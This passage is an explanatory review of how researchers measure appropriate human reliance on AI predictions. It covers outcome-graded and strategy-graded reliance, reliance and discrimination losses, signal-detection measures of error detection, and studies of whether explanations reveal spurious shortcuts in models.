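The obvious remedy for the raw measures is to check each prediction against the right answer. *Outcome-graded reliance* does this, judging a decision to follow or reject a prediction by whether the prediction turned out to be right:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

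This requires a right answer to check against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* observes that personal and moral advice may not have one. If an AI advises someone to report a friend for cheating, there may be no later event that proves the advice right or wrong. Even when there is a right answer, a sensible decision with an unlucky result still counts as a mistake in the table, so some researchers prefer to grade decisions by what could be expected in advance.

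The table has the same weakness as the agreement rate. If a person and an AI independently make the same mistake, it records over-reliance, although the AI didn't influence the person. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically as well as statistically, because leading someone to abandon a correct answer is different from repeating an error the person had already made.

Their solution is to ask for a first answer and count only the cases in which the AI could have changed it for better or worse. This gives two ratios, which they call *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. In plainer terms, they are rates of correct switches and correct refusals:

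correct-switch rate = correct switches to the AI ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right

correct-refusal rate = correct refusals of the AI ÷ cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

In the hundred-case example, the person's first answer is wrong and the AI is right on 20 cases, while the person's first answer is right and the AI is wrong on 10. Both are right on another 60, so the final score is 60 plus the number of cases where the person correctly switches to the AI's answer or correctly keeps their own.

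| How the person decides | Correct switches | Correct refusals | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 75 |
| Always follows the AI | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 80 |
| Chooses with some skill | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 82 |
| Always chooses correctly | 20 of 20 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 90 |

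Both ratios are needed because someone can get a perfect correct-refusal rate by always ignoring the AI, or a perfect correct-switch rate by always obeying it. The first three people in the table cannot tell good predictions from bad, and each person's two percentages add up to 100. Anyone who follows the AI at random will also have a sum of 100 on average, however often they follow it. A sum above 100 means the person followed right predictions more readily than wrong ones. The person with some skill has a sum of 140, and beats the AI alone by choosing correctly in 22 of the 30 disagreements.

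Schemmer and colleagues tried out the ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered alone, then again after seeing the AI's prediction. For half of the participants, LIME also highlighted the words that had influenced the prediction. The AI was right about 86% of the time in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time.

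| | No explanation | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct-switch rate** | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| **Correct-refusal rate** | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| **Trust, out of 7** | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Explanations raised correct switches by about nine points, a borderline statistically significant result, and did not clearly change correct refusals. Stated trust hardly changed, so a researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

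In the study by Schemmer and colleagues, the rates at which people without explanations refused wrong advice and followed right advice add up to 101.5%. That is almost exactly what one would expect if they kept their first answer about 70% of the time whether or not the AI was right, though the researchers took the high refusal rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations the sum is 108.3%, which would be a modest improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

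The researchers argue that people didn't just become more willing to follow the AI, because correct refusals would then have fallen too. They did fall slightly, by 2.4 points. If people had become nine points more willing to follow every prediction, correct refusals would have fallen by about nine points. With 199 participants in the analysis and standard errors of about three points on each rate, the experiment can't reliably distinguish these possibilities. People were also right only about 55% of the time on their own, so they may have had little basis for deciding whether to believe the AI.

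Explanations can also move the two ratios in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed similar examples with ones that showed important features. The examples led to more correct switches than the features did, but to fewer correct refusals than no explanation. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how often each kind of case comes up and how serious each kind of mistake is, which the ratios don't measure.

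### How the score can rise without better judgement

Two numbers are awkward to report, and many studies combine them into one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when they do. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high, while an AI (GPT-5.1) gave its own verdict, which was right for 75% of the listings. The AI had judged each car from the photographs alone, from the technical specifications alone and from both together.

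All participants saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, and some saw written explanations. The researchers' main measure, which they call appropriate reliance, was the share of final decisions that were correct:

| | No explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall verdict only** | 61.8% | 63.9% | 2.1 points |
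| **Separate verdicts as well** | 63.1% | 66.9% | 3.8 points |

Averaged over both rows, the improvement was statistically significant and supported the hypothesis that explanations increase appropriate reliance. Dividing the decisions by whether the AI was right gives a different impression:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI when it was right** | 69.9% | 74.6% |
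| **Overrode the AI when it was wrong** | 40.0% | 37.7% |

People who saw explanations followed correct advice more often. They also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations affected people differently depending on whether the AI was right, so they warn against reading the improvement as evidence that explanations helped people recognise errors.

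The overall score rose anyway because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The combined score is a weighted average:

combined score = 0.75 × (share of right advice followed) + 0.25 × (share of wrong advice overridden)

The 4.7-point increase in following adds 0.75 × 4.7, or about 3.5 points. The 2.3-point drop in overriding subtracts 0.25 × 2.3, or about 0.6 points. The net gain is about 2.9 points, midway between the two gains in the first table.

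With an AI of this accuracy, people who become 10 points more likely to follow any given prediction will score 5 points higher on average, even if they have learned nothing about when it errs. The same change would make no difference if the AI were right half the time, and would lower their scores if it were right less often.

When people saw the separate verdicts, they followed the AI's advice more often when it was right (74.7% instead of 69.8%), but overrode it less often when it was wrong (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The average score still rose by about 2 points, though the gain wasn't statistically significant. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes would have lowered the score slightly.

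The change came entirely from listings on which the two separate verdicts agreed. When people could see this agreement, they caught only 25% of the AI's errors, down from 37.5%. Mishra and colleagues had chosen listings on which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason for extra confidence. When people saw the verdicts disagree, they behaved much as they did when they saw only the overall verdict.

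None of the four groups reached 75%, the score they would have got by accepting every verdict. Participants overrode the AI in about 30% of decisions, and roughly two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Getting such people to follow the AI more is a benefit if the only aim is to judge prices correctly. But people usually hope an explanation will help users decide when to follow the AI, which is a different benefit.

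The study also shows that reliance scored by whether the advice was right can easily become a measure of decision accuracy. When there are only two possible answers, a person decides correctly either by following right advice or by overriding wrong advice, so a single score that counts both is the same number as decision accuracy. Anyone who uses that score as a reliance criterion is judging explanations by decision performance. The information about reliance is in the two separate rates, how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice.

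### What researchers count as appropriate

Researchers who say that an explanation improved appropriate reliance may therefore mean different things. Raees and Papangelis sorted the 22 experiments in their review into three approaches. Ten used the traditional approach, which compares the person's final answer with the AI's prediction and the correct answer. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which starts from the person's first answer. The other two used Cabitza and colleagues' *dominance* approach, which assesses whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

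The three approaches give different labels to the same behaviour:

| What happens | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both begin wrong, and the person keeps the answer | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| The person begins wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
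| The person begins right, the AI is wrong, and the person refuses | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

The second row describes what a designer would want an AI to achieve, but it counts as a form of over-reliance under the dominance approach.

The first row can make a large difference to the numbers. In the hundred-case example, the AI is wrong on 20 cases, and the person who never follows it independently gives the same wrong answer on 10 of them. By the traditional measure, this person over-relies on the AI in half of the cases where it is wrong, but by Schemmer and colleagues' measure, they never over-rely on it.

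Even studies that share an approach may report different measures. Of the 22 experiments, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and only 8 reported a measure of under-reliance. Ten reported the correct-switch rate, 9 reported the correct-refusal rate and 8 reported the plain agreement rate, which doesn't measure whether anyone was right. A study that reports only over-reliance will favour an interface that makes people suspicious of everything, because it doesn't count the good advice they reject.

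Raees and Papangelis also tallied the results of experiments that tried to improve appropriate reliance, through explanations and other means such as second opinions or making people think before they see the AI's answer. Seven experiments reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no explicit effect. Tasks and interfaces varied widely, which probably explains much of the disagreement, but the choice of measure could also explain some of it.

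Researchers also haven't agreed on the level at which reliance becomes appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues propose a demanding threshold for their framework, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. By that standard, neither group in their hotel-review experiment relied on the AI appropriately, even though the group with explanations made more correct switches.

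## Appropriate reliance judged by what could be expected in advance

Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the AI's prediction is right, which people usually don't know when they decide whether to follow it. Fok and Weld therefore think it is a poor standard for judging people's behaviour. They would rather ask whether the decision was sensible given what the person could have expected at the time.

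They object that outcome grading works only in retrospect. If a patient goes to the best doctor in the world and the treatment fails, it seems wrong to conclude that the patient shouldn't have gone. They also object that two indistinguishable decisions can get different grades. Suppose a bank receives two loan applications with the same details, and the AI predicts that both applicants will repay. The loan officer follows both predictions, but only one applicant repays. By outcome grading, the officer relied on the AI appropriately in one case and over-relied in the other, although the officer couldn't have known from the applications which applicant would default.

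The objection about timing matters less to a researcher, who often knows the right answers before an experiment starts. Luck also averages out to some extent. If 90 of 100 such applicants repay, an officer who approves them all makes 90 correct decisions and one who refuses them all makes 10, so the totals rank the two officers correctly. But a problem arises when researchers report over-reliance separately, as the share of wrong predictions that people followed. The officer who approved everyone followed all ten wrong predictions, an over-reliance rate of 100%. That officer could have lowered the rate only by refusing applicants who each had a 90% chance of repaying.

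### Rare errors and perfect reliance

Fok and Weld give a more extreme example, in which a person has been right in 60% of cases and the AI in 99.999%, or all but one in 100,000. If the person is unsure about a case, following the AI is plainly sensible. But if the AI is wrong in that case, then judged by the outcome, the person has over-relied. Overriding the AI more often would hardly help. Someone who overrode 1,000 of the 100,000 predictions at random would have a 1% chance of catching the error and would reject at least 999 correct predictions.

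Their other example concerns two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time when working alone, Blake 50%, and the AI only 10%. The AI's explanations are so good, however, that both people can always tell whether its prediction is right. They accept the right predictions and work out the other images for themselves:

Avery's accuracy = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

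Blake's accuracy = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%

Both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, because they follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The only exceptions are images where they independently pick the same wrong category as the AI. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 999 categories, this would happen to Avery in about 2 images out of 10,000. In a set of 1,000 images, Blake gets 450 wrong, and nearly all of those errors count as appropriate rejections of the AI.

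The example needs a task with many possible answers. With only two, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction automatically gives the right answer, so both people would score 100%.

The example of Avery and Blake is also a problem for the standard that Fok and Weld prefer. Both people accept the AI's prediction when they can expect it to be better than their own answer and reject it when they can't, so their reliance is also faultless by that standard. The example doesn't favour either standard, because it shows that people can rely on an AI perfectly by both and still make poor decisions. Fok and Weld accept this, and they consider overall performance a better objective than either kind of reliance.

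### What the expectation is based on

*Strategy-graded reliance* is appropriate when a person follows the AI in cases where it can be expected to do better than they would, and rejects it in the others. Over-reliance means following an AI that can be expected to do worse, and under-reliance means rejecting one that can be expected to do better. Under this definition, the loan officer's two decisions get the same grade, and so do all the decisions to follow the AI that errs once in 100,000 cases.

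What someone can expect depends on what they know, and Fok and Weld distinguish four kinds of information. The most basic is the *track record*. If the AI has been right more often than the person, it may be appropriate to defer to it every time. But this policy can't produce complementary performance, because the person's score will be the same as the AI's.

People who know the *features of the case* can be more selective about when to rely on a prediction. A camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers often override it when they see a snowy landscape. They can do better than the camera alone because they know something about when it fails.

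The *prediction itself* can also be informative. A cautious AI might rarely give false positives, so a user could accept its positive predictions and scrutinise only the negative ones. Finally, the user may have an *explanation*, though Fok and Weld argue that this rarely adds anything useful to the other three unless it helps the user check the answer.

The same behaviour can therefore be appropriate for one person and not for another. A beginner who knows only that the camera is usually right does nothing wrong by leaving it on automatic in the snow, whereas an experienced photographer who does so is over-relying. So an explanation can change what counts as appropriate reliance by giving people a reason to treat some cases differently.

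Judging reliance by expectations also requires deciding whose expectation matters. If it is the person's own, ignoring the AI counts as appropriate for someone who wrongly believes they are better than it, and a misleading explanation could make bad decisions count as appropriate just by changing what people expect. Fok and Weld recognise that performance may suffer when people misjudge their accuracy relative to the AI's, but their definition doesn't specify how well founded the expectation has to be. A usable measure needs a standard for what a person should have expected.

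### Reliance and selection as separate losses

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide such a standard in *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also published as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

Guo and colleagues were responding to an apparent contradiction in earlier studies. People helped by an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow it too little. Yet when researchers grade each decision by its outcome, they often attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong predictions, which is over-reliance. Guo and colleagues think the confusion arises because grading by outcome mixes up how often people follow the AI with how well they choose when to follow it.

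Their framework treats each case as a choice between two answers, one from the person working alone and one from the AI. It then builds up in steps:

1. The *reliance level* is the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own.
2. The *rational baseline* is the score from always following the AI or always keeping the person's own answer, whichever is better.
3. The *rational benchmark* is the score that the ideal decision-maker would expect. This decision-maker sees the case, both answers and any explanation, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the better one. The reliance level that results is the appropriate one.
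4. The *matched benchmark* (Guo and colleagues call it the mis-reliant rational benchmark) is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The ideal decision-maker ranks the cases by the AI's expected advantage over the person, then follows the AI from the top of the list until reaching the required number.

The gap between the rational benchmark and the person's actual score then divides into two parts:

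reliance loss = rational benchmark − matched benchmark

discrimination loss = matched benchmark − actual score

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the difference between the rational benchmark and the rational baseline, which is the most anyone could gain by combining the person's answers with the AI's.

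The losses are measured in points because the reliance level alone doesn't show how much a mistake matters. If the person and the AI are both guessing, the person can expect the same score whether they follow the AI always, never or half the time. Wrongly following the AI also loses far fewer points on average when the AI is nearly as likely to be right as the person than when it is far less likely.

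### The losses in a hundred cases

In the hundred-case example, the rational baseline is the AI's score of 80. Assume for now that the available information always reveals who is right when the person and the AI disagree. The ideal decision-maker then chooses correctly in all 30 disagreements, following the AI in 20 of them, and scores 90. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 20 out of 30, or 67%, and no one can gain more than 10 points over the baseline.

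Suppose someone follows the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements, which is the right level of reliance, but picks those 20 at random. On average, they follow the AI in two-thirds of the 20 cases where it is right, for 13.3 correct answers, and keep their own answer in one-third of the 10 cases where they are right, for another 3.3. With the 60 cases that both get right, they score about 76.7. An ideal decision-maker with the same reliance level would score 90, so the reliance loss is 0 and the discrimination loss is 13.3 points.

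Someone who always follows the AI has a reliance level of 100%, which is over-reliance, and scores 80. An ideal decision-maker forced to follow the AI every time would also score 80, so the discrimination loss is 0 and the reliance loss is 10 points. Dividing the losses by the 10 points available gives 1.33 for the person who picks at random and 1 for the person who always follows.

The same calculation works for the other people in the example:

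| How the person decides | Reliance level | Score | Matched benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 70 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 75 | 85 | 5 | 10 |
| Follows it in 20, picked at random | 67% | 76.7 | 90 | 0 | 13.3 |
| Chooses with some skill | 67% | 82 | 90 | 0 | 8 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 80 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

Relying on the AI at the ideal rate does not guarantee good decisions. The person who follows it at that rate but chooses at random when to do so scores lower than the person who over-relies. An explanation that moved someone from always following the AI to following it in 20 randomly chosen disagreements would bring their reliance to the appropriate level but lower their score by 3.3 points.

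A discrimination loss of zero can also be misleading. People who always follow the AI, or never do, have no discrimination loss, even if they can't tell when the AI is wrong, because they don't choose which predictions to follow.

The ideal level of reliance is best only for someone who can tell when the AI is right. The AI is right in two-thirds of the disagreements, so the person who picks at random gains, on average, a third of a point for each extra disagreement in which they follow it. Unless they can learn to choose better, they should follow it in every disagreement.

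Suppose instead that the available information doesn't reveal who is right, so nothing distinguishes one disagreement from another. The ideal decision-maker would then follow the AI in all 30, because the AI is always more likely to be right, and would score 80. The person who always follows the AI now has the appropriate reliance level and no loss of either kind. The person who picks 20 at random is under-relying, and their whole loss of 3.3 points is reliance loss. Both people behave and score as before, but the first is no longer classed as over-relying, and the second is classed as under-relying rather than failing to discriminate. Researchers who use the framework therefore have to identify the available information correctly before they can say what people did wrong.

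### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from published experiments, including Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews. In that study, the AI was far more accurate than people, who were barely better than chance. Even an ideal decision-maker could gain little by consulting them, so the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's own score. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

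Participants scored below the AI whatever form of help they got. They followed it too rarely, and even an ideal decision-maker who followed it equally often would have scored below it. Participants' choice of when to follow the AI therefore can't fully explain the result.

Lai and Tan's participants did better when they saw a statement of the AI's accuracy than when they saw a heatmap of influential words. In the reanalysis, reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy figure. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure gave people information about how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, which a heatmap doesn't. The figure was the same for every review, so it is a little puzzling that it would help people decide on which reviews to rely on the AI. Perhaps it led them to defer to the AI on the reviews they were least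 sure about.

Guo and colleagues found a very different problem in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, though they reanalysed only its logic questions. Participants had beaten the rational baseline but covered only a small part of the distance from there to the rational benchmark. They followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would in every condition, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations didn't significantly reduce either loss.

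Over-reliance sometimes does little harm, partly because an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI slightly too often will choose the extra cases where doing so is least harmful. On a question with four options, the person and the AI may also give different wrong answers, and then it makes no difference which answer the person chooses.

The two studies call for different remedies. Lai and Tan's participants would have done better by following the AI more often, but making participants in the logic task more suspicious of it in general would have achieved little. Guo and colleagues recommend designing explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, instead of explanations like LIME's, which describe only how it reaches its predictions. They caution that in practice, a change meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

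### Problems with the benchmark

To find the rational benchmark, researchers have to estimate how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each situation. This is difficult when every case is different. If a hotel review appears only once in the data, the estimate reflects only whether each of them was right that one time. An ideal decision-maker built from such estimates knows the outcomes in advance, which brings back the hindsight that strategy grading was supposed to remove.

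The resulting error can be large. Suppose that in the hundred-case example, the only useful information about a disagreement is whether the case is routine or unusual. The AI is right in 16 of the 18 routine disagreements and in 4 of the 12 unusual ones. The best policy is to follow it in routine cases and override it in unusual ones, which gives 60 + 16 + 8 = 84 correct answers. A researcher whose estimates fit the data too closely would set the benchmark at 90. Someone who followed the best policy, and so used the available information perfectly, would appear to have lost 6 points: 2 by following the AI in 18 disagreements instead of 20, and 4 by following it in some of the wrong cases.

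Guo and colleagues treat the overfitted benchmark as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, estimate the best choice for each group, and check the estimates on data they had set aside. Their main results use the upper bound, but the lower bound supports the same conclusions. For the logic questions, discrimination loss is still the main source of loss.

The framework also needs people's unaided answers. For the logic questions, Guo and colleagues model a participant's unaided answer as a draw from the answers people gave to the same question, which may differ from what that participant would have said. Participants could be asked to answer first, but that may affect their reliance. In a reanalysed 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who saw the AI's recommendation together with the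 defendant's profile had a smaller reliance loss than those who first made their own prediction.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) compares how often people agree with an AI and how often their final answers are right. It avoids relying on unaided answers, partly because many real decisions don't include them. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions and a person accepts 7 of its answers. If they reject the three wrong answers, they get all 10 questions right. If they reject three right answers, they get only 4. If they reject a mix, they get 6 or 8. The agreement rate is 70% in every case.

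Their approach also shows when someone agrees with an AI too rarely to be more accurate than it. On yes-or-no questions, a person can outperform the AI only if their agreement rate exceeds twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%. The threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time.

The definition of over-reliance is cruder without unaided answers. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that people over-rely, in general, when they agree with the AI more often than it is right. In the hundred-case example, someone who chooses correctly in every disagreement agrees with the AI on 90 cases, while the AI is right on only 80. This person would count as over-relying because they make the same mistake as the AI on 10 cases, even though they never follow it when their own answer was better.

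Guo and colleagues' framework leaves those 10 cases out, which can also be a weakness. Its ideal decision-maker has to choose between the person's answer and the AI's, so an explanation that led someone to notice that both were wrong could raise the score above the supposed maximum. The framework does not yet cover numerical estimates, where people often settle on a figure between their own and the AI's.

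Discrimination loss, even when measured accurately, doesn't show why people chose badly. Guo and colleagues point out that people may have misjudged either the AI's chance of being right or their own. Better information about when the AI errs would help those who misjudge the AI, but those who overestimate themselves may also need to know how well people usually do on the task. Someone convinced that all their own answers are right will keep overriding the AI, however clearly an explanation shows when its predictions can be trusted.

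## Error detection, or whether people can tell that a prediction is wrong

To follow an AI only when it is right, people need to be able to tell when it is wrong. This ability, error detection, is easy to confuse with suspicion, a readiness to reject predictions whether or not they are wrong. A loan officer who rejects every prediction rejects all the wrong ones without being able to tell which ones they are.

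### Detection and suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory, which they developed to study perception and memory, to separate the ability to tell cases apart from the tendency to favour one answer. The cognitive-science encyclopedia OECS points out that a test of memory for faces has to include unfamiliar ones, because otherwise someone with no memory could get a perfect score by claiming to recognise every face.

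A test of error detection likewise has to include right predictions as well as wrong ones, and it produces two rates:

hit rate = wrong predictions flagged ÷ all wrong predictions

false-alarm rate = right predictions flagged ÷ all right predictions

The measure of detection, called d′ or d-prime, combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that every prediction looks wrong to the reader to some degree, that wrong predictions look more wrong on average than right ones, and that the reader flags any prediction that looks wrong enough to exceed a threshold. The distance between the two averages is d′, which is 0 if wrong and right predictions look the same to the reader.

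Suppose an AI makes 100 predictions, of which 20 are wrong, and two people check them:

| | Wrong predictions flagged | Right predictions flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selective reader** | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| **Suspicious reader** | 16 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 80% | 50% | 0.84 |

The suspicious reader catches more errors but is worse at telling wrong predictions from right ones. If the selective reader lowered their threshold until they also flagged half of the right predictions, they would catch about 17 errors.

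The criterion, −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], measures the threshold. A lower criterion means that a person needs less evidence before flagging a prediction. It is about 0.29 for the selective reader and −0.42 for the suspicious one.

A reader can be good at detecting errors and still judge fewer predictions correctly than someone who flags nothing. The selective reader judges 76 of the 100 predictions correctly, while someone who flagged nothing would judge 80 correctly. The suspicious reader gets only 56 right, catching four more errors than the selective reader but raising 24 more false alarms. Catching those extra errors might justify the false alarms if each error is a missed cancer and each alarm takes a minute to check.

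*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that scoring only hits (errors caught) rewards people for being suspicious. It recommends including surprising but true statements, so that people lose marks for changing them. Most tests also contain few errors, so hit rates of 0% or 100% are common, and d′ is undefined for both. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total number of errors before calculating the hit rate.

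An interface can change someone's threshold without improving their ability to discriminate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in the UK judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Recommendations made people more willing to say that a theme was present, lowering their criterion by about 0.19, or by 0.34 when accompanied by an explanation and information about uncertainty. Neither discrimination (d′) nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

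A hit in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI mistake, so the experiment doesn't directly test error detection. But it shows how an explanation could change which mistakes people make while their accuracy stays about the same.

### Wrong predictions and flawed models

So far an error has meant a wrong prediction about one case. People may also want to know whether a model has a systematic flaw, such as relying on an irrelevant cue, which researchers call a *spurious signal* or a shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images.

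A model like this can be right most of the time. If the tagged hospital treats many people with arthritis, the tag predicts arthritis well in both the training and test images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that this is why such models keep scoring well on standard tests. The model starts to fail when another hospital uses it.

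An explanation can expose the flaw without showing whether a particular prediction is wrong. Suppose a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the model, highlights the tag. The physician knows that the model made its prediction for a bad reason, but the patient may still have arthritis, in which case rejecting the prediction would be a mistake.

Conversely, an explanation can expose an error without showing how often the model makes such errors. Suppose a language model's answer gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and links to a page that gives 1923. A reader who checks the page catches the error immediately, but can't tell whether the model often misreads dates.

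Even when an explanation displays a flaw, people may not act on it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of patients' breathing failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. These are the changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

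| | Prediction only | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard AI** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Systematically biased AI** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the heat maps explaining the biased models' predictions plainly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Showing clinicians the heat maps still recovered only about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a benefit of up to seven points, so the study doesn't show that the heat maps were useless, but they clearly weren't an adequate safeguard.

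An accurate explanation can also distract people from a flaw. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Because most candidates of every background pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, slightly below the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting success for everyone.

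The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each, with the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy statistics. Another saw those statistics along with charts of how the candidate compared with others and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed which features the model used. The profiles showed the similar candidates' actual exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted that every Black man would fail.

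People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other groups. They also followed more of its errors (89.3% versus 75.3%) and trusted it more than people who saw only the prediction and basic background. Twelve of the 28 people in that last group raised concerns about race or gender, more than in either group with extra information. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

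### Looking for an unknown shortcut

Earlier demonstrations had made explanations seem well suited to finding flaws in a model. In one famous case, LIME revealed that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help find such flaws when users, like the engineer in their example, don't know what flaw to look for.

The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to one class of training images, so that models would learn to use it. They then added the same signal to new images and counted how often the model switched to that class. A model counted as flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal. The researchers therefore knew how each model really behaved.

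The researchers tested three types of explanation: heat maps, scores for how much human-chosen concepts mattered, and lists of the most influential training images. Heat maps highlighted a visible tag when a model relied on it, but they were less effective at revealing the blur. They also gave false alarms. For models that classified dog breeds, the researchers scored how closely each heat map resembled one that highlighted only the tag. Depending on the method, the scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for the flawed model and 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal model. Someone looking at these maps would have had little basis for telling the two models apart.

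In a user study with 200 people, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. The researchers warned half of them about possible spurious signals. The median ratings were:

| | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Heat map** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
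| **Concept scores** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential training images** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that only concept scores led participants to reject the flawed model conclusively, and only after a warning.

Signal detection suggests a slightly different reading, because it measures detection by the gap between the ratings of the normal and flawed models. The gap in median ratings was one point for both heat maps and concept scores, with or without a warning. For people who saw concept scores, the warning lowered both ratings by a point, as greater suspicion would. These explanations may have helped people tell the models apart a little, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle the matter. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputed the more pessimistic conclusion. It scored explanations differently and argued that some of them may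 reveal unknown shortcuts.

The 2022 experiments used older vision models, but the difficulty persists in newer work. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), people saw concept-based explanations that indicated whether an AI had taken a scene's background into account, but they didn't seem to care whether it had.

Some researchers search for shortcuts automatically by comparing many cases. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for models that classify text. To check whether a model treats the word "stunning" as a sign of a positive review, for example, the method collects negative reviews that contain the word and measures whether the model calls them positive more often than negative reviews without it. It then tests the cues that pass this screening on altered texts. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for unknown cues inside vision models, and suppressing the ones it found substantially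 improved accuracy for the group where accuracy was lowest on two standard datasets. *SpurLens* (2025) found significant reliance on spurious cues in every multimodal model it examined.

These methods need large collections of cases, and *UNMASK* also needs the right answers. A physician with one patient has neither, so it may be unreasonable to expect an explanation of a single prediction to reveal a systematic flaw. The physician needs a way to check the prediction for that patient.

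### Fok and Weld's argument for verification

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide a case only to the extent that it allows *verification*, which means checking whether the AI's answer is correct without solving the problem from scratch. By "helps" they mean that it contributes to complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

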